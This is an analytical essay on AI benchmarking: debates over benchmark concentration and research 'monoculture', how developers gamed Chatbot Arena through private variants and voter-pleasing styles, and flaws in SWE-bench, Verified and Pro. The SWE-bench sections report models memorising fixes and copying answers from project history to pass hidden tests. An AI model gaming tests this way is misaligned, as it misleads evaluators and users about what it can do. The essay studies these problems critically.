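Criticism of a benchmark did not seem to deter developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after this estimate. However, the test was new that year and its use would probably have grown anyway, which weakens this evidence.

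### How both counts can be true

In a hypothetical field, ten benchmarks have 30 uses between them. One has 12, another has 8, a third has 3, and the remaining seven have one each. Seven in ten benchmarks appear only once, so the list looks even more scattered than the 2025 catalogue. But the top two account for two-thirds of all use, and the Gini coefficient is 0.59, almost the same as for the median research task in 2020. Baack and colleagues' headline figures give every benchmark equal weight, whether it is an obscure test or AIME, while Koch and colleagues measured how much each dataset was used.

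The two groups also treated obscure tests differently. Koch and colleagues left out any dataset used only by its creators, and datasets like these are much of the reason the 2025 catalogue looks scattered. Papers With Code also listed many obscure datasets. Of its 4,384 datasets, 3,760 had fewer than five papers and eight had more than 500 uses each.

The 2021 count also measured each task separately, while the 2025 percentages pool mathematics, programming, images and everything else. If there were 30 tasks and everyone working on a given task used the same benchmark, crowding within tasks would be at its maximum, but a pooled catalogue would still list 30 benchmarks, many of them relevant to only a few developers.

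The two counts may reflect a real difference in practice. A reviewer can refuse a paper until it reports a result on the standard dataset, but nobody can demand this of a press release. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly now, and 71.9% of those in the catalogue had come out in the previous three years. But the counts don't show that the field as a whole moved from a few shared benchmarks to many scattered ones after 2020. Language research, from which most of the 2025 models descend, was already the least concentrated area in the earlier count, and concentration there had grown more slowly, if at all. Baack and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could check by calculating a Gini coefficient for each task.

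### The monoculture thesis

Both groups counted benchmarks, but the larger dispute is about the variety of methods researchers use. A field can have hundreds of benchmarks while its researchers try only one kind of method. Companies used all 231 benchmarks in the 2025 catalogue to advertise large neural networks.

Koch and Peterson call AI research a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop very productively and nothing else. (Bernard Koch also led the 2021 count.) They argue that benchmarking created the conditions for this by rewarding one quality, accuracy. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers competed on benchmarks but also cared about other qualities. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning favoured methods that needed few examples and little computing time, and Vladimir Vapnik's favoured simple ones. Decision trees were easy to explain, and support vector machines came with mathematical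 guarantees. With the data and computers of the time, each family of methods was accurate enough to compete.

After the ImageNet contest of 2012, researchers knew that more data and faster chips raised the scores of neural networks more than those of other methods. By then the main conferences usually required a record score for publication, so the safest plan was to make a small change to the best existing network. Bigger networks also cost more, so large companies began to lead the research. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

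*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. These networks are so opaque that theorists and reviewers struggle to judge them any other way, so the field relies on benchmarks even more.

Besides conducting interviews, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches to AI. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013. The number on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew quickly.

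This is good evidence that the field narrowed, but much weaker evidence that benchmarks were the cause. By 2013 researchers had been using benchmarks for some 25 years, and several families of methods had flourished in that time. Something else must have changed, and Koch and Peterson themselves name the obvious candidates: graphics processors, large datasets and corporate money. Benchmarks may have made the field narrow faster and more completely by showing everyone at once which method was ahead.

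A field can also narrow because one approach is better, as chemistry did when it abandoned phlogiston. "Monoculture" is a criticism only if the field dropped something worth having. Koch and Peterson give examples of methods that people could explain and that needed less data and electricity, and these are real losses. But adding benchmarks would not bring such methods back if every benchmark measured accuracy.

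### Ideas that have to survive low scores

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lotfi and colleagues make a more general case using exaptation, a term from biology for the reuse of a trait for something other than what it evolved to do. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. The bones had to survive for other reasons before they could be used for hearing.

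They argue that ideas work the same way. Bernhard Riemann developed his curved geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and general relativity used it about sixty years later. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw pictures quickly, and neural networks turned out to use the same arithmetic. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each number in a neural network, is in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors by Seppo Linnainmaa. The thesis didn't mention neural networks, so no benchmark for them could have identified it as promising.

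Lotfi and colleagues call the harm of losing such ideas an "exaptation tax". Even a method built on a good idea has to beat rivals that have had years of work on their settings, software and hardware. Most researchers lack the resources to match that work for a fair comparison, so they work on something else. Bourlard and colleagues made a narrower version of this argument about speech recognition in 1996. The newer concern is harder to address, because an idea may turn out to be useful for a problem that has no benchmark yet.

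### Two examples under pressure

Lotfi and colleagues' main example is the neglect of neural networks around 2000. They say support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so researchers reasonably but wrongly switched to them.

Neural networks were still at least as accurate as support vector machines on MNIST's digits, but Koch and Peterson report that neural networks lost favour largely because they were hard to train. Backpropagation could settle on a poor solution, so researchers had to adjust the settings and start again, and their processors were badly suited to the job. Support vector machines came with guarantees that neural networks lacked.

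So the neglect had a good deal to do with convenience and theoretical taste, the kinds of judgement that benchmarks are supposed to displace. Researchers who cared only about scores would have had little reason to abandon neural networks. Yann LeCun, who worked on them during those years, later compared preferring methods with good theory to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

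The second example is machine translation. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco published a neural approach in 1997, but until about 2014 the dominant systems were statistical, learning from counts of how words and phrases had been translated before. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks "eventually validated" neural translation and object only to the delay.

Benchmarks are hard to blame for all seventeen years. A neural system built in 1997 would have been worse at translating, so a low score would have been correct. Koch and Peterson date the first big acceleration of neural networks with graphics processors to 2007. That leaves about seven years in which an established benchmark could have been the main obstacle, and researchers spent part of that time working out how to train large networks. Benchmarks may therefore have caused a delay of a few years, which still matters but is much less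 than the full gap suggests.

Translation also supplies the best counterexample. Attention, a technique that weights other words by their relevance to the one a network is processing, came out of work on translation. It is now central to language models, and researchers adapted it for AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues rightly describe this as exaptation. But DARPA had already brought benchmarks to translation, after first doing so for speech. Lotfi and colleagues reply that translation researchers had their own conferences and standards, which kept them distinct from the rest of machine learning. If so, separate communities matter more than freedom from benchmarks, and several benchmarks might help keep communities separate.

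### Plural evaluation

The position paper mainly proposes that conferences judge papers by several standards at once, without averaging the scores. Researchers would not have to give up benchmarks. Suppose reviewers give one paper 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for performance, and another 7 for both. The second has the higher average, 7 to 6. If the conference instead fills half its places from a ranking by novelty and half from a ranking by performance, the first paper has a good chance of getting in.

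Lotfi and colleagues would also use a lottery to choose among papers of nearly equal quality, because reviewers' preferences among such papers are mostly noise or shared habit. They would treat sharp disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of originality. They also want funding that lets exploratory work run for a limited time before anyone evaluates the results. They cite a mathematical model by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who communicate less take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the right answer.

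Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez proposes a related remedy in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*. Researchers would state an idea, say what pattern it predicts in a model's behaviour, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. Mixup, for example, trains networks on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions. If it works as its inventors thought, the network's answer should change smoothly as one picture fades into the other. A researcher can check this on a small model without setting a benchmark record.

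Both proposals would help with the problem Koch and Peterson identified, because they reward something besides accuracy. But they also return power to reviewers, who would have to decide what counts as novel, and researchers can exaggerate novelty at least as easily as they can tune a model for a benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they cannot tell which neglected ideas deserve neglect, and accept that some of the work they protect will fail.

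### The reply from history

Defenders of benchmarks can point to neural networks and neural translation, which both won acceptance by getting better scores. Theorists who disliked them had to concede that they performed better, just as linguists had to with hidden Markov models. A public test lets researchers show that an unfashionable idea works without first persuading the people who dislike it. Computer vision researchers dropped decades of hand-designed methods within about two years of losing to neural networks, and a committee would probably not have moved so fast. AlphaFold and modern language models also came out of the benchmark era.

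Before benchmarks, the field had plenty of variety and little agreement. Koch and Peterson describe rival schools that worked on small artificial puzzles and promoted their results with large promises. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, appeared in *Science* under the headline "Human Brains Replaced?"

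Much of the money went to a few laboratories. Edward Feigenbaum, who benefited from the system, recalled that students of the leading figures were "in" and other people were not. An outsider like Simon Funk, who competed for the Netflix Prize, would have had trouble getting his ideas considered.

Neural networks had their worst setback in those years. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, whom Koch and Peterson describe as jealous of Rosenblatt's publicity, published a book with Seymour Papert proving that simple perceptrons could not solve a certain class of problems. The proof was correct but did not apply to networks with more layers. Even so, interest in neural networks collapsed and did not recover until the late 1980s. Neural networks, the idea Lotfi and colleagues most want to have protected, fared worse under open debate than they ever did under benchmarks, though a benchmark might not have saved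 the perceptron either, since it would probably have scored badly.

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, explains that a shared score lets researchers put theoretical disputes aside and quickly see whether a change helped. Campolo thinks this works best when a community accepts a single benchmark, which is an argument against having several. The drawbacks are that everyone's attention stays on the current best result and that researchers can't learn from the score whether the community chose the right task.

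Lotfi and colleagues can fairly object to a comparison with AI's early history, because they propose several kinds of evaluation and AI before 1987 had hardly any that worked. Computers were also too weak then to test most of the field's theories. The 1990s and 2000s are closer to what they propose, since researchers in that period relied on theory and peer review as well as benchmarks. Koch and Peterson consider the period extremely productive. Most researchers gave up on neural networks in those years, but a few carried on and could still publish.

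They are less convincing on the risks. They write that the downside of being wrong is "some inefficiency", but the early decades of AI suggest that a field without agreed standards can lose much more, including most of its funding. Their case is stronger for goals such as interpretability, where researchers have no agreed standard of success to lose.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

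The position paper's examples are all ideas that eventually succeeded, because nobody can name the ones that disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues accept this and compare themselves to conservationists, who protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They also cite a study in which Joel Klinger and colleagues found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening. Like the count of neural network papers, this is evidence of narrowing but not of what the field lost.

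For a better test, researchers could draw a random sample of papers from around 2000 whose methods scored below the best of the day, then give each method modern hardware, more data and as much tuning as its successful rivals received. If a fair number caught up, that would suggest benchmarks had led the field to discard many good methods. If almost none did, the discarded methods were probably mostly weak. ImageNot could not show this because it tested designs that were already influential. Even a fair sample would miss ideas whose value lay in another field, so researchers would also have to trace how the old papers were later used.

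Timing could help to separate the effects of benchmarks and hardware on the variety of methods. Speech researchers adopted shared tests in 1987, and other communities followed at different dates. If variety fell soon after each adoption, that would suggest benchmarks were responsible, but they would seem a less likely cause if it held up everywhere until graphics processors arrived. Koch and Peterson's count of papers suggests that variety did hold up until then for AI as a whole, but they did not break the count down by community.

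The lottery that Lotfi and colleagues propose would also produce unusually good evidence of how much conference acceptance matters to an idea's survival. If a conference accepted papers of similar quality at random, the accepted and rejected ones would differ only by luck, and researchers could compare what became of each group ten years later. If the rejected ideas did just as well elsewhere, acceptance would matter less than the position paper assumes.

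## Chatbot Arena: how a dominant leaderboard was gamed

Company announcements in 2025 had few benchmarks in common, and each developer chose which scores to show. Chatbot Arena offered an outside ranking that every developer could quote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and now belongs to a company called Arena.

### Two answers and a vote

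A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and receives answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before picking the better one, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses the site's votes to study how users' standards change, notes that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

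In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to mark answers on the same scale. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The site first used Elo ratings, which come from chess, and then switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a rating R, and the probability that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

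P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties. A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare models that have never been paired, if a chain of other matchups connects them. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

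### What fixed tests could not offer

Most language benchmarks need an answer key, but nobody can write one for a request such as improving a cover letter. Benchmark questions also usually stay the same, so they can end up in the training data. On Chatbot Arena, users supplied new questions every day and judged the answers. Chiang and colleagues compared a sample of the votes with experts' judgements and found good agreement. The site also let people use the latest models for free, which attracted more voters.

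Arena gave AI companies a single outside score for something close to what they were selling. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely quoted their Arena rankings when they launched models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

But voters can prefer an answer for its length or formatting. The operators tested this by adding length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation as separate influences on the vote. Arena reported that two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, then fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. A developer could therefore gain points by changing how a model wrote, without making its answers more accurate.

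### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the downloadable model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had favoured.

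The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the public version to the site. They said that Meta's reading of their rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). AINews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites his remark as a sign that well-funded companies use benchmarks for marketing.

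### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on the site in the month before the launch. Developers could enter unreleased models under false names, see their ratings and publish only the one they liked best. Google had ten private variants between January and March 2025, Reka, a start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. The team drew on two million contests involving 243 models. Eight of its thirteen members worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the operators about how rarely its model appeared.

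Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 variants all have a true rating of 1,300, and chance variation in the votes gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant has only about a 2% chance of measuring above 1,320, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 27 will. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, so the published model appears about 20 points better than it is. Most of this inflation comes from the first few variants, since the average is already about 6 points with two variants and 15 with ten, but only 22 with fifty.

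A 20-point difference matters little to a user, since it raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 53%. It matters more to a developer, because ratings are close together. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

Real variants also differ in quality. The team entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models in between, although the margins of error were wide enough that luck could explain part of the gap. A developer with many variants can find out which style voters prefer instead of having to guess with only one.

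### Who gets the users' questions

Each contest also gives developers a real user's question that they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of this data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but incomplete source materials had received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open models had received 8.9%. Developers got a larger share if they tested private variants or if the site showed their models more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. Developers who ran their own models saw every question sent to them, but those whose models ran on another company's computers could ask for only 20% of the data.

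Old questions were useful because users sometimes asked them again. Of the questions the site sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, so the site's questions were less fresh than its reputation suggested.

To measure how much this data helped, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena and keeping the rest of the training the same. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions that the site's operators had selected from users' requests. They then had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

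| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. Singh and colleagues concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the gain was specific to the Arena. MMLU is a weak check on this, because practice with users' requests is unlikely to help much with multiple-choice questions about law or chemistry. Another test of open-ended requests, from people who don't use the site, would have better shown whether the model had become more helpful or had only learned Arena users' tastes.

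### Models that leave early

The site also almost stopped showing most older models in contests. Singh and colleagues found that this had happened to 205 of the 243 public models, though the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be affected than proprietary ones.

Retiring models can distort the ratings because the mix of questions changes. English fell from more than 80% of questions in April 2023 to little more than half by January 2025, and Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired in 2023 would never get credit for it. Its old results also affect the ratings of the models it played. In the team's simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through, as the second task was becoming more common, changed the order of the remaining models.

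Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, state that reweighting votes keeps ratings unbiased no matter how often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for a model having few votes, but it can't supply votes on questions the model never received.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the charge of favouritism. The operators said that their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Counting models that handle images, they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. They said they showed the best models more often because users preferred them.

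They also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data, and put it at 40.9%. The two sides mostly disagreed about which models to call open. The two groups of open models in Singh and colleagues' estimate add up to 38.6%.

The main dispute was over how much private testing raises a rating. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere reported about 50 points from twenty. The operators replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that such results depend entirely on how much the simulated variants are assumed to differ. Using real votes, they estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

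The operators' estimate is reasonable for identical variants. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is roughly 347/√n points after n votes. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, so the highest-rated of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points above its true rating. The 10 points of noise in the earlier example correspond to about 1,200 votes. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, their ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems far too much for versions of one model.

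But the operators' calculation leaves out real differences between variants, which was the researchers' main objection, according to The Decoder. The operators answered that helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. That is fair if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. The Llama 4 episode suggests they can be a poor one, since Meta did not offer its most popular variant for download.

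The operators were right that the ArenaHard experiment involved no human votes, so the doubled win rate doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's for models in general, but the match could be worse for models trained on the Arena's own questions. The operators were also right that the ratings of 1,069 and 1,052 were within each other's margin of error. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two such ratings benefits from chance differences between them.

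### New rules

LMArena's operators first planned to mark a rating as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. But on 18 September 2025, according to their *Leaderboard Changelog*, they began marking the rating of every model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model received enough new votes. That year they also tightened their limits on repeated questions, which now remove about 10% of votes, and began discarding votes from people who seemed to vote arbitrarily.

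New votes reduce the exaggeration. Suppose a model has 1,000 votes from private testing and a rating 20 points too high because its developer picked the luckiest variant. If 2,000 new votes are unbiased and the site weights all votes equally, the exaggeration falls to about 7 points. But new votes don't correct for a style that pleases voters, because the new voters have much the same tastes.

The current rules address the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that launches a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. However, developers may still test several private variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit, such as three variants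 at a time, but the rules require neither.

### A business built on the ranking

In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, and users had submitted more than ten million comparisons. Its only direct competitor, Yupp, had closed in March. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October. Arena now earns money from companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to avoid rules they would dislike, though this doesn't mean that a customer can buy a better rank.

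Arena now also measures more than votes on chat answers. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signs such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or asks the model to try again. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows how hard such signs are to score. One measure, "steerability", originally gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction. A model that made no mistakes earned nothing, so in September Arena changed the measure to count every reply it could judge. Arena's *Product Changelog* also lists rankings, introduced in July, in which a program trained on past votes replaces the voters, so developers who have learned to please voters may do well on these rankings too.

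The original text leaderboard is still running. Arena added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra to it in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

### Distrusted and still used

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena's, to those based on fixed tests. Researchers who worked on language felt pressure to compare their results with the top models, while those who studied privacy, computer systems or how people use computers did not.

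Leaderboards had less direct influence than this might suggest. Seven of the eight participants chose models mainly on other people's recommendations, and one put the share at 90%. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The interviewers showed them examples of both kinds of leaderboard, so some of the distrust and the preference for voting may have been a first impression. The participants were all students or postdoctoral researchers, recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. A colleague's recommendation may itself be based on a leaderboard, and the study couldn't detect this by interviewing only the person who received the advice.

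Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use. For many projects, a cheap model that loses slightly more than half its contests is a better choice than an expensive one at the top.

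## SWE-bench and its successors: a coding benchmark replaced twice

Chatbot Arena depends on voters, whose tastes a developer can learn to please. Programming seems to offer a more objective test, because a computer can run a model's code and check whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023 by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, applied this kind of check to fixes for bugs in real software and soon became a standard test of AI coding ability. AI developers later moved to a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, and then to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended each replacement in turn but no longer recommends either.

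### From a bug report to a hidden test

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs and ask for features in posts called issues. To fix an issue, a programmer submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the official code. Careful programmers also add tests, short programs that run the new code and check the result.

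Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch, a list of lines to change, without seeing the tests or the human programmer's solution. A scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it resolves.

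The average issue was 195 words long and the average project had 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix changed about 33. Claude 2, the best model in 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, partly because it often wasn't shown the files it needed. A search program chose the files, and in almost half of the tasks it found none of the relevant ones. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.8%.

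The software around a model continued to affect its score. On an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search program and 28.3% with a later system, so a SWE-bench score measures a model and its tools together.

### The first repair

A programmer writes tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion with colleagues, so the tests can be unfair to someone who has read only the original issue. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user pointed out that the program ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test passed only if the program displayed a warning about this setting in the exact words the maintainers later agreed on, which a model had almost no chance of guessing.

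OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers judging each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3%, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

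GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026 the record on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. To find out whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had material flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in another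 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description.

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of how the code is organised. A user filed an issue because the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that programmers add to show whether a value is text, a number or something else. The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import a function of that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a model fixes the diagrams but calls its function something else, the import fails and the model gets no credit.

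The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, of which about 82 were flawed. OpenAI had picked the 138 because a strong model struggled with them, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model would struggle. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of Verified would be flawed, and a model that could solve only the fair tasks would score at most 83.6%.

Models soon passed that level. A June table in R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. That allows only 25 failures, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code or memorized them during training. The engineers may also have labeled some tasks as unfair when they were only difficult. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

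There is good evidence that models have memorized some of the answers. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one human fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix and its line numbers from the task's identification number alone. These examples show contamination, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning might also have solved the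 task without remembering it, so the examples don't show how much memory raised the models' scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### Five months with Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed *SWE-Bench Pro* with several of these problems in mind. The team, at the data company Scale AI, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. It left out small edits, which were common in Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks needed only one or two changed lines. The average human fix in Pro changed 107 lines in four files. The team also gave each task a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions that the tests expected, which would have made the pylint task fair.

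To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues used public code only if it had a copyleft licence, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. They expected legal risk to deter companies from training on such code. They published 731 of the tasks, kept 858 secret to check for overfitting later, and based the other 276 on private code bought from start-ups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the published tasks but only 15.7% of those from start-ups. Memorisation may explain part of that difference, but business software may also be harder for models.

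Scores on the published tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited those tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the published set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Unlike the figure for Verified, this estimate covers the whole published set, but it could be too low because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

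In a task from the Open Library project, the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The engineers also judged that the tests for 9.4% of the published tasks checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the average score, so the average can look reasonable even when many individual results are wrong.

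OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. It had a commercial reason to do so. Its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on Pro, well behind Fable 5's 80.0%, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI released a new model the same week.

But Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, had already removed Pro from a combined ranking of coding agents in June, because some models had copied the answer from the project's recorded history of changes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE, and OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76, overtaking Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8 at 73. Changing this one test reversed the order of two leading systems, whereas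 rebuilding ImageNet's test set barely changed the ranking of models.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, suggest that such flaws are common. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect more than 34,000 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major problems in 25.7% of them. The share was 14.1% for coding tasks and 42.2% for safety tasks. On Verified, it flagged the pylint task without having seen OpenAI's audit. Leaving out the Verified tasks it flagged raised models' average score by 9.9%. The totals are rough, because the auditing program makes mistakes. It identified 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had found on their own.

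### Would the maintainers accept it?

Even a fair test checks only whether code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and is easy to change later. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI models. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

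The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so review is a noisy measure too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers would merge for 34% of the tasks therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, which the tests were not meant to detect, but others failed to fix the issue or broke other parts of the program, which the tests should have caught.

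The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller today.

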